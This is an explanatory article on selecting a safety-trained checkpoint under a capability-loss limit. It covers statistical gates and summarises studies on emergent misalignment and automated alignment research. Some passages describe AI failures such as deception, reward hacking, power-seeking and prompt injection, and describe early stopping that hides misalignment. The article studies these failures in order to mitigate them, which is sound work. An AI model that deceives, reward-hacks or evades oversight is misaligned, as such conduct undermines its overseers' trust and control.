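# Choosing a training checkpoint when safety must improve and capability loss is capped

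## What has to be decided, and an example run

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete model that the developer can run, test or release. When training ends, the developer must choose one. The simplest approach is to keep the final checkpoint without looking at the others.

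Evaluating several checkpoints from a run can turn up a better one. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 completed runs of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In the median run, the most accurate checkpoint beat the least accurate by 3.5 percentage points. Part of that gap is luck, since a checkpoint that happens to suit the test questions will score higher.

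Choosing a checkpoint is harder when the training is meant to make the model safer. Safety training often reduces general ability, so the checkpoint that best resists misuse may also have become worse at arithmetic. One sensible way to choose is to set a limit in advance on how much ability the developer will give up, then keep the safest checkpoint within that limit. This is difficult mainly because the scores are noisy and because "safety" and "ability" each cover several different things.

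A developer also can't assume that safety moves steadily in one direction during training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on ordinary material such as school maths and science questions, and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Accuracy on the trained task rose almost throughout, while safety generally got worse over the first two passes and then recovered. The training was meant to improve capability rather than safety, the reverse of the case considered here, but the number of training steps was clearly a poor guide to how safe a checkpoint was.

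### The terms

The baseline is the model before the safety training, and the developer measures every gain or loss against it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The safety objective is the quantity the developer wants to maximize, such as the share of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into helping with something harmful) that the model resists, or an average over several safety benchmarks.

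A candidate is any checkpoint or model that the developer might pick. Its capability loss is the baseline's score on a capability benchmark minus the candidate's score, in percentage points, so the loss is negative if the candidate scores higher. Researchers often call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax in the same way, as general capability before safety training minus general capability after it. Some writers use the term more broadly, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, also includes how complicated a safety technique is to implement.

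Papers differ on whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the loss as dependent on how a model is trained and tested, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a cost. The second position looks better supported. Sun and colleagues list data choice, refusal calibration, optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity among the possible causes, and a loss with that many causes should vary considerably from run to run. If it does, there is something to gain from choosing the checkpoint carefully.

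A benchmark score is only an estimate. As *evalci* (2026) puts the point, an evaluation is an experiment, and its result is a noisy reading of an underlying quantity. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by imagining that the questions in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the test could have contained. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one such draw and the score on the whole pool. If every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

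SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a range built so that it would contain the true score in about 95 of 100 repeated draws.

If a model answers 70% of 300 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 75%. Smaller tests have larger standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points for a model that solves half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

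Even these figures can be too optimistic. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are not. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

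A paired comparison gives two models the same questions and analyses the difference question by question, instead of comparing two separate averages. Luck in the choice of questions then hits both models alike and largely cancels. In Miller's formula,

SE(difference)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. Suppose both models have the standard error of 2.6 points from the example above. Treated as unrelated, their difference has a standard error of 3.7 points. With a correlation of 0.5 it drops to 2.6, and with 0.8 to 1.7. Checkpoints from one run share most of their history and should stumble over many of the same questions, so they are good subjects for pairing. It costs nothing extra if the developer has kept the individual answers.

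### The problem stated formally

Write C for the set of candidates and b for the baseline. Let S(c) be the true safety of candidate c, K(c) its true capability, and m the capability limit, the largest capability loss that the developer will accept. The problem is then:

maximise S(c) over all c in C, subject to K(b) − K(c) ≤ m

If the developer knew S and K, it could rule out every candidate that loses more than m and choose the safest of the rest. But it sees only benchmark scores, each of which equals the true value plus an error of unknown size and sign. These errors can make a candidate appear to be on the wrong side of the capability limit. Measured capability loss includes the errors in both the candidate's score and the baseline's. The candidate with the highest measured safety may also rank first only because error raised its score.

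S and K are single numbers, but a real evaluation produces several scores for each, so someone has to decide whether and how to combine them. The developer also has to choose the limit m, because it expresses how much usefulness they are willing to give up for safety, which testing can't determine.

### An invented run

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 steps of safety training and saves a checkpoint every 200 steps. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better in every column. A high sycophancy score therefore means that the model rarely agrees with a user who is wrong.

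| Model | Step | Jailbreaks | Honesty | Sycophancy | Mean safety | Knowledge | Maths | Instructions | Mean capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| A | 200 | 50 | 68 | 83 | 67 | 70 | 60 | 79 | 69.67 |
| B | 400 | 62 | 72 | 85 | 73 | 70 | 59 | 78 | 69 |
| C | 600 | 84 | 70 | 80 | 78 | 72 | 62 | 71 | 68.33 |
| D | 800 | 72 | 77 | 88 | 79 | 69 | 57 | 77 | 67.67 |
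| E (final) | 1,000 | 90 | 84 | 90 | 88 | 66 | 52 | 71 | 63 |

Checkpoint E has the best result in every safety column, but it has lost 8 points in maths and 9 in following instructions. Checkpoint A has lost almost no capability and has improved the least in safety.

C and D differ by only one point in mean safety, which another draw of questions could easily reverse, but their scores on individual benchmarks are quite different. Most of C's safety gain comes from jailbreaks, and its sycophancy score has not changed, while D has improved on all three safety benchmarks. C's mean capability is down by less than 2 points, but that average includes a 9-point fall in instructions, partly offset by small rises in knowledge and maths. D's capability losses are spread more evenly.

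Reasonable selection rules will lead to different rows of this table, because "as safe as possible without losing too much capability" can be read in several ways. A developer who limits the loss in the mean score may choose a different checkpoint from one who limits the loss on each benchmark. Penalizing lost capability, or requiring every safety score to improve, can change the choice again.

### The Anthropic study

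The main real case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do what safety researchers usually do, which is to think up ways to train an unwanted behavior out of a model, try them, and build on the ones that work.

The Anthropic study covers ten such habits, or alignment failures. Four concern honesty: deception (saying what the model knows to be false), sycophancy, hallucination (making claims that a given source does not support), and answering confidently instead of admitting it doesn't know. The other six are giving in to jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), revealing personal information, seeking power, reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants), and social bias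 (letting a person's demographic group influence what the model writes).

For each failure, the researchers chose one small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model had to start between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark for that failure. A higher score would leave little room to improve, and a score near zero may mean that the model lacks the skill to do the task. A typical safety benchmark had around 200 test examples.

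Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until progress stalled. In each round, an agent read the shared notes and the leaderboard, wrote up a training method, submitted its code to a monitor that barred the use of benchmark data and of text generated by stronger models, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. For jailbreaks, the benchmarks disguised harmful requests with an added string of characters, a role-play persona or a rewording. The agents tried to raise a single score that combined the benchmarks and fell to zero if any of them failed to improve. Across all runs, they produced 1,601 methods.

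Each trained model also had to get through a capability gate, a pass-or-fail test that excludes a candidate whatever its safety score. The gate used samples from three well-known benchmarks:

- MMLU tests knowledge, with four-option multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. The gate used 300 of them.
- GSM8K tests maths, with grade-school word problems that take several steps of working. The gate used 200, and only the final number counted.
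- IFEval tests instruction-following, with requests that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The gate used 200 prompts, and the model had to satisfy every instruction in a prompt to score on it.

A method failed if its model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the baseline's, so only a large loss could cause a failure.

Two further tests checked whether the improvement extended beyond the benchmarks the agents were working on. The first was a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw and which tested for the same failure with different material. For hallucination, for example, the model had to judge summaries from a separate dataset. The second was Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and holds a simulated conversation with the model under test, and a second model, the judge, scores the transcript.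 In the study, the conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The judge rated the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the post that introduced the tool, its scores are rarely useful in absolute terms but generally informative for comparing models.

The researchers took the leading methods on the leaderboard and chose the one with the highest held-out score. They then tested that method with Petri and on a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size of the original, so Petri played no part in the choice.

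By Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, depending on the failure. These are the winners' scores, so they are probably somewhat inflated.

The study chooses among separately trained models, each made by applying a different method to the same starting model, rather than among checkpoints of one run. The formal problem is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how the candidates were produced. A rule must select one candidate from a finite list, given a common baseline and noisy safety and capability scores for each candidate.

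The differences affect how much luck can inflate the winner's score. The invented run has five candidates, while the agents scored roughly 150 methods for a typical failure. The agents could also use earlier scores to design their next method, whereas checkpoint C would have been the same whatever A scored.

Selection within a single run plays a small part in the study. For comparison with the agents, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed their own ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, reprints one for reducing deception. The proposal is to keep the checkpoint that least often contradicts its own stated beliefs on the family of prompts it handles worst, provided the model has not started to hedge more or lost too much of its ordinary behaviour. The researcher who proposed it expected the choice of checkpoint to matter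 more than any of the training settings.

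## Choosing which checkpoints to compare

The developer should fix the list of candidates before seeing any scores. Otherwise it's too easy to keep adding candidates until one looks good. Fixing the list means deciding how often to save checkpoints, which other models to include, and whether to choose among runs with different random seeds. The developer also has to decide which measurement will rank the candidates.

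### How often to save

Saving every 200 steps gives the invented run five candidates. If the developer had saved only every 400 steps and at the end, the candidates would have been B, D and E. The developer could not have chosen A, which lost the least capability, or C, which had a large gain on jailbreaks.

Saving every 50 steps would give 20 candidates to test. A set of tests the size of Anthropic's takes 1,300 to 1,700 answers per candidate, or 26,000 to 34,000 for all 20. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many turns, take far more computation per question. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) recorded a loss figure that took little computation every 200 steps, but could run its four benchmarks on only four checkpoints. More candidates also make it more likely that a checkpoint is chosen because of a lucky score, a bias measured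 in a later section.

On a fixed budget, extra checkpoints also leave fewer questions for each. Chang and colleagues found that going from 32 validation questions to about 310 made the chosen checkpoint 0.32 percentage points more accurate on maths. On commonsense tasks, going from 32 to 1,024 added 0.87 points. They didn't directly compare adding questions with adding checkpoints, but testing five checkpoints on 200 questions each seems better than testing 20 on 50 each.

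The best evidence on where to find good checkpoints comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad habit starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They also trained matching copies on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. To measure alignment, they gave each model 240 unfinished sentences and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score three completions of each from 0 to 10.

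They saved checkpoints over about 40 training steps. Starting from the end, they went back to the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code twin (p ≥ 0.05). They then measured how much of the task the model had learned by that point:

task learned = (initial security score − current security score) / (initial security score − final security score)

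A value of 100% means that the checkpoint already writes code as insecure as the final one does. Seven of the 23 runs ended in emergent misalignment:

| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% |
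| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the last safe step, and five of the seven had learned at least 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein say the safe checkpoints typically fall between steps 8 and 24, but three of the seven come later, so no single stopping step would suit all of these runs. They also say they saved a checkpoint every 5 steps, but every step in the table is a multiple of four.

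Schreiber and Goldstein capped the loss of alignment and tried to keep as much task skill as possible, which is the reverse of the case considered here, but timing matters in the same way. If the wanted change comes early and the unwanted one late, some checkpoints in between will have most of the benefit and little of the unwanted change, and the developer has to save often enough to catch one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this interval was short. With one seed, it had learned 93% of the task by step 8 and was misaligned by the next checkpoint.

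Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help if the model becomes misaligned at the same time as it learns the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. Eleven had their last safe checkpoint between steps 1 and 4, so saving from step 5 onward would have missed them all, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. But those early checkpoints had made, on average, only 39% of the total improvement in training loss, and none had reached 90%, so they weren't much use. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the subject matter, because bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the questions about harm in their alignment test.

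Calling a checkpoint "safe" also overstates the evidence when the test only found no significant difference. With one seed, the fully trained Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points below its counterpart trained on secure code, but the run counted as free of emergent misalignment because p was 0.051. Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a gap of 1.02. The backward search adds another bias because it stops at the first checkpoint that passes. Each extra checkpoint in the misaligned stretch is another chance of a false pass, so a denser grid will tend to put the last safe step too late.

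The range of safe checkpoints can also depend on the benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 passed the alignment test as late as step 36. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the same run's last safe checkpoint was step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task.

Early stopping showed another weakness when Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained version and 21 to 27% for the secure-code version. Stopping early therefore seems to have hidden much of this model's misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better. Under a prompt to be evil, its early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the secure-code version.

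Checkpoints can also be too close together. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein tried to make their own checkpoints of GPT-4o by training on one slice of the data at a time. Small slices produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped over the transition. They lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

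A sensible compromise is to save checkpoints often, test a widely spaced subset first, and then test the checkpoints near the best one. The developer should write down in advance which nearby checkpoints qualify, because otherwise the second round is just a search for a better score. It also makes sense to save more often early in training, when the medical runs changed fastest.

### The baseline, the final checkpoint and blends

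The baseline should always be a candidate. Its capability loss is zero by definition, so at least one model on the list will always be within the limit. If the rule selects the baseline, training has produced no safety gain within that limit, which the developer needs to know. The final checkpoint should also be a candidate because the developer would have kept it without any selection. A later section covers how much selection improves on it.

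A developer can also create candidates that training never passed through, by mixing the weights of the baseline and a checkpoint:

blended weights = (1 − α) × baseline weights + α × checkpoint weights

With α = 0.5, the blend lies halfway between the two. Sun and colleagues treat this kind of merging as an established way to limit capability loss and use it as one of their baselines. A halfway blend won't necessarily have half the safety gain and half the capability loss, so each blend needs its own tests. Adding three blends for each of the five checkpoints in the invented run would turn five candidates into 20. It is simpler to leave blends off the main list and test them only if no checkpoint passes.

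### Choosing within a seed or across seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Changing it can greatly change which steps produce good checkpoints. Qwen3-235B was last safe at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, so a developer who copied the stopping step from the first run would have kept a misaligned model from the second. The truthfulness results for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base differ even more between seeds. The last safe checkpoint had learned the whole task with seed 100, but only 6% of it with seed 200.

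Choosing within each seed, by picking one checkpoint per run and averaging the results, estimates how well the training method and selection rule will do on a typical run. Choosing across seeds, by pooling all the checkpoints and keeping the best one, suits a developer who needs only one model to release. But three seeds of the invented run would give 15 candidates, and the score of the best one would poorly predict the result of a fourth run.

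Research on methods should therefore choose checkpoints within each seed. Chang and colleagues do this, and they also group all the seeds of a given setup when they calculate confidence intervals, because runs of the same model on the same data are not independent evidence.

### What to rank by

Ranking checkpoints by the safety objective itself requires each one to write answers, which a person or program then scores. Validation loss takes less work to measure because the checkpoint doesn't have to write anything. It measures how badly the checkpoint predicts reference answers that it didn't train on.

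Loss is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint. Across 81 runs, Chang and colleagues found that choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by loss by 0.74 points (95% interval 0.38 to 1.14). The checkpoints with the lowest loss were on average less accurate than the final ones. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a clearer mismatch in agents trained on a teacher model's demonstrations. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the data, but the checkpoint that did best on the development questions always came from the third pass or later.

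A likely reason is that loss measures how probable the model finds one particular wording. A model can become less likely to reproduce the reference answer while still getting the question right. The mismatch could easily be worse for safety, since there are many good ways to refuse a harmful request, and the loss on a few example refusals is weak evidence of whether a new jailbreak will work.

Chang and colleagues also tried choosing a checkpoint without an answer key. They found the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints in a run, then chose the checkpoint whose answers matched these most often. This beat choosing by validation loss by 0.90 points. But it seems a bad fit for safety training, which aims to change the model's answers. If only the last two of five checkpoints resist a jailbreak, the most common answer is the harmful one.

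In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model is rewarded for good answers, so the training logs already contain a score. But a model that has learned to exploit the reward will also score highly. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using only part of the log. For each checkpoint, the method takes the questions from the preceding 100 steps, keeps the few per cent on which the model was least certain of its answers, and averages the rewards on those.

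They tested the idea on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Each model trained on three maths datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and saved ten checkpoints over 1,000 steps. Three models and four maths benchmarks gave 12 comparisons per dataset, in which five ways of choosing a checkpoint competed for the highest average score:

| How the checkpoint was chosen | GSM8K | DeepScaleR | GSM-symbolic |
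|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on uncertain questions | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Last checkpoint | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Reward on a validation set | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The last figure for validation reward is a count of wins from the published scores, where a "win" means beating the other four methods. That is easier than finding the best of the ten checkpoints. Ties also count as wins, and in one comparison four of the five methods scored exactly 75.4. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned the share of uncertain questions on MATH-500, one of the four test benchmarks, so the case for their own method is weaker than it looks in the table. The poor showing of validation reward is still a reason not to trust a score just because it is held out. For safety training, the safest course is to spend the compute to generate answers on the safety and capability benchmarks that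 the rule uses.

### Comparing two training methods

A ranking signal can favour one training method over another. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement*, the researchers compared the loss curves of three methods, and choosing by loss would have kept step 600 for all of them. Of the checkpoints tested, step 600 was the best for one method, but step 1,396 was the best for the other two. Comparing the methods at step 600 would therefore have unfairly favoured the first one. A fair comparison of two methods uses the same saving schedule, number of candidates, seeds and ranking signal for both, and also reports both final checkpoints.

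Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, used a different signal to choose the checkpoint for each method they compared. Their method, ReSO, adjusts a model's internal representations so that actions people judge morally similar also have similar representations. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Both ran for 1,000 steps, with a validation check every 25. The researchers chose the ReSO checkpoint by how well its representations matched human judgements and the DPO checkpoint by how often it preferred the better answer. They also logged each method's progress on the other's target.

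Li and colleagues then tested the chosen models on nine benchmarks they had not used for training or selection. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded 26% of the time before training, 15% after ReSO and 38% after DPO. Some of the gap between ReSO and DPO could come from the signals used to choose checkpoints. In a run where Li and colleagues tested attacks during training, the match with human judgements explained 86% of the variation in attack success across ReSO checkpoints, so choosing by that match was close to choosing by safety. Accuracy was not a useful guide to safety for DPO, because DPO training raised accuracy and attack success together.

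Selection can't explain most of the difference, though. Attacks on ReSO's final checkpoint, which involved no selection, succeeded 17.8% of the time, well below the 24.5% at the start of the DPO run.

The choice of checkpoint also affected the control, which was ReSO training with the human judgements shuffled. The control's match with the real judgements rose briefly and then fell back. Li and colleagues kept the checkpoint at the peak, which they acknowledge left some real structure in the control. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the control achieved nearly half of ReSO's reduction in HarmBench attacks (4.4 of 9.2 points). Reporting the control's final checkpoint as well would have shown how much of that reduction came from stopping at the peak.

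## Setting the capability limit and testing whether a checkpoint stays within it

After settling the list of candidates, the developer has to decide how much capability a checkpoint may lose and how strong the evidence must be that it stays within that limit. The standard of evidence can matter as much as the limit. In the invented run, either three checkpoints or none meet a limit of 3 points per benchmark, depending on how the developer tests the losses.

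### Where the limit comes from

The best basis for a limit is the loss that users would notice. A 3-point loss in maths means the model in the invented run gets 43 out of 100 problems wrong instead of 40. Someone who uses the model to draft emails may never notice, but a company selling a maths tutor probably would. No formula can settle this, so the developer has to look at the extra errors and judge whether the people who rely on the model could accept them.

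A sensible minimum for the capability limit is the variation between repeated training runs. If retraining the baseline with different random seeds moves its maths score by a point either way, a limit of half a point would hold safety training to a standard that the baseline's own training doesn't meet. But this variation shouldn't set the limit by itself, because a sloppier training process would then get a looser limit. It is also separate from the standard error, because adding test questions reduces only the standard error.

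Convention is the weakest basis for setting the limit, as clinical trials show. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin, which corresponds to the capability limit. In the 1990s, most antibiotic trials submitted to the US regulator used a conventional margin that changed in steps with the better drug's success rate. The margin was 20 percentage points if that drug worked in 70 to 79% of patients. A 1997 European guideline proposed 10 points regardless of the success rate, so the same data could meet one standard and fail the other.

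Europe's medicines regulator, the EMA, tells drug companies to state the margin in the trial protocol and to justify it on both clinical and statistical grounds. It adds that no rule can cover every clinical situation. Stating the limit in advance matters just as much for checkpoints, because a developer who has already seen the scores will find good reasons for whichever limit favors the checkpoint they prefer, such as 3 points for D or 2 points for B.

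Spotify has the same problem when it tests a new feature on some users. Its teams track guardrail metrics, which the feature must not harm, such as podcast listening when the feature promotes music. In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg argues that choosing a margin is useful mainly because it makes a team say how much loss in one metric it will accept for a gain in another.

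A limit can be absolute, such as 3 points, or relative, such as 5% of the baseline's score. In the invented run, 5% comes to 3.5 points for knowledge, 3 for maths and 4 for instructions. Relative limits suit quantities with no fixed scale, such as sales, but work badly for a benchmark on which the baseline already scores very high. A baseline that scores 98% could lose 4.9 points under the 5% rule, which would more than triple its errors.

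Absolute limits are easier to interpret but can be too loose for weak baselines. Guessing scores 25% on a four-option test like MMLU, so a model that scores 28% could fall to chance and stay within a 3-point limit. Benchmarks where the baseline scores this close to chance shouldn't be used to decide whether a checkpoint passes.

The developer also has to choose whether to limit the loss on each benchmark or the mean loss. With a 2-point limit on the mean, C is the safest checkpoint that qualifies, despite its 9-point fall in instruction following. With a 2-point limit on each benchmark, C fails and the developer keeps B. A limit on each benchmark is the better default, because someone who needs the model to follow instructions doesn't benefit from its extra knowledge.

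### The standard error of a loss

The checkpoint and the baseline answer the same questions, so only the questions where one is right and the other wrong affect the loss. Let q be the share of questions that change in this way, L the observed loss and n the number of questions, with q and L written as proportions. The paired standard error is

SE = √( (q − L²) / n ), or approximately √( q / n ) when the loss is small

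Suppose that 40 answers (10%) change on a 400-question test, 22 from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. The checkpoint has lost a net 4 questions, or 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If both models scored around 70% and the developer ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 3.2 points.

The 10% is an assumption for the example, and a developer should count how many answers change in their own results. A checkpoint from late in the run will probably differ from the baseline on more questions than an early one. If 20% of the answers change, the developer needs twice as many questions to get the same standard error.

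Every checkpoint is compared with the same baseline answers, so a baseline that scores high by chance makes them all look worse. When a model's answers vary between attempts, it makes sense to run the baseline several times and average the scores.

### Three gates

A developer can turn the limit into a gate in three ways:

- The observed-loss gate passes a checkpoint if **L ≤ m**.
- The significance gate passes a checkpoint if its loss is not statistically significant, which means **L ≤ 1.645 × SE**.
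- The non-inferiority gate passes a checkpoint if **L + 1.645 × SE < m**.

The figure 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of error in one direction. The EMA recommends a two-sided 95% interval instead, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and makes the test somewhat stricter.

The significance gate checks only whether the data show some loss, however small, so it doesn't use the limit m. As Schultzberg describes it, passing a significance test means finding no evidence of harm, while passing a non-inferiority test requires evidence that any harm is smaller than a stated tolerance.

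In the invented run with m = 3 for each benchmark, checkpoints A, B and D pass the observed-loss gate, with worst losses of 1, 2 and 3 points. C and E fail because each lost 9 points in instructions. The other two gates depend on the size of the test, as the next table shows for the same observed losses.

| Questions per benchmark | Paired SE (points) | Largest loss the significance gate allows | Who passes it | Loss must be below this for the non-inferiority gate | Who passes it |
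|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.16 | 5.20 | A, B, D | −2.20 | nobody |
| 400 | 1.58 | 2.60 | A, B | 0.40 | nobody |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 1.16 | A | 1.84 | A |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.82 | nobody | 2.18 | A, B |

The significance gate gets easier to pass as the test gets smaller, so a developer could get a damaged checkpoint through by using fewer questions. If 10% of answers change on a 25-question test, the models differ on only two or three answers, which is too few for any statistical test to show a significant loss.

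The non-inferiority gate, by contrast, gives the developer a reason to test properly, because more questions make it easier for a good checkpoint to pass. With only 100 questions, a checkpoint would have to beat the baseline by more than 2.2 points. D never passes, because its observed loss equals the limit and leaves no room for error.

The same checkpoint can fail the significance gate and pass the non-inferiority gate. With 4,000 questions, A's 1-point loss is statistically significant, but the data also show that the loss is below 3 points. YHEC (2021), a health-economics group's report on non-inferiority, explains that in medicine, if the whole confidence interval lies between the margin and no difference, the new treatment is statistically worse, but not by enough to matter clinically. Similarly, a developer who has agreed to give up as much as 3 points should accept a statistically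 significant loss of 1 point.

### Which mistakes each gate allows

A gate can pass a checkpoint that has lost too much capability or reject one that is within the limit. The next table gives the approximate chance that a checkpoint passes on one benchmark, again with a 3-point limit and 10% of answers changing.

| True loss | Questions | Observed-loss gate | Significance gate | Non-inferiority gate |
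|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100 | 83% | 95% | 24% |
| 0 points | 2,000 | over 99% | 95% | over 99% |
| 3 points | 100 | 50% | 76% | 5% |
| 3 points | 2,000 | 50% | under 1% | 5% |
| 6 points | 100 | 17% | 40% | under 1% |
| 6 points | 2,000 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

A gate based on observed loss can pass a checkpoint that exceeds the limit or reject one that stays within it. A checkpoint whose true loss is exactly at the 3-point limit passes half the time, however many questions the test includes. Adding questions does make the gate more reliable for checkpoints further from the limit.

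On a 100-question test, the significance gate has a 40% chance of passing a checkpoint that has lost 6 points, twice the limit. On a large test, it rejects checkpoints for losses within the limit.

Under the non-inferiority gate, a checkpoint whose capability loss is at or beyond the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever the size of the test. But when the test is small, the gate also rejects many checkpoints whose loss is within the limit. With 100 questions, about three in four checkpoints with no loss at all would fail.

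The non-inferiority gate seems clearly best for a final choice, because it's the only one of the three where passing supports the claim a developer wants to make, that the loss is smaller than m. Spotify's experience suggests that teams can learn to use it. According to Schultzberg, new teams commonly start with significance tests, which don't require a margin, but almost all use non-inferiority tests for their guardrails within a year.

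The observed-loss gate is still useful for a first pass over many checkpoints. It needs no standard error, and in the invented run the developer can use it to rule out C and E with little risk of a mistake.

### How many questions the test needs

The test needs enough questions to pass a harmless checkpoint most of the time. If the checkpoint's true loss is L₀, the number required is

n = q × (1.645 + z)² / (m − L₀)²

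where z depends on the chance of passing, which statisticians call power. For 80% power, z is 0.842. With 10% of answers changing and no true loss, a 3-point limit needs 0.10 × 2.487² / 0.03², or about 690 questions. Halving the limit takes four times as many.

The unpaired column below uses the standard formula for two independent groups, which *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives for online experiments. The formula replaces q with twice the variance of a single answer. The figures assume scores near 70% and the same one-sided 5% level.

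| Capability limit | One benchmark, paired | Each of three benchmarks, paired | One benchmark, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 690 | 1,100 | 2,900 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 2,470 | 6,500 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 9,900 | 26,000 |

Testing a 1-point limit takes many questions even with pairing, and some benchmarks have too few. If 10% of answers change, the tightest limit that HumanEval's 164 problems can test at 80% power is about 6 points, so a developer can't test a 1-point limit on HumanEval at that power.

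The number of questions required also rises steeply as the true loss approaches the limit, because the formula depends on the gap between them. If A has truly lost 1 point in instructions, the gap to a 3-point limit is 2 points and the test needs about 1,550 questions. If B has truly lost 2 points, the gap is 1 point and the test needs about 6,200. If D has truly lost 3 points, there is no gap, and no test is large enough to pass it reliably.

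The middle column of the table is for a checkpoint that has to pass on three benchmarks. If each test has 80% power and their errors are independent, a harmless checkpoint passes all three 51% of the time. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) show in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that with ten independent guardrails at 80% power each, a harmless change passes them all less than 11% of the time.

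Their remedy is to divide the allowed chance of a false rejection among the guardrail benchmarks. For an overall chance of 20% and three benchmarks, each test may wrongly reject a harmless checkpoint 6.7% of the time. That raises the corresponding z to 1.50 and the number of questions needed per benchmark from 690 to about 1,100.

The 5% chance of a false pass doesn't need to be divided among the tests, because a checkpoint must pass all of them. If a checkpoint has lost too much maths ability but nothing else, it will pass the maths test at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can't raise that figure. This limit applies to the decision about one checkpoint. Testing many checkpoints creates more chances for a false pass, which a later section covers.

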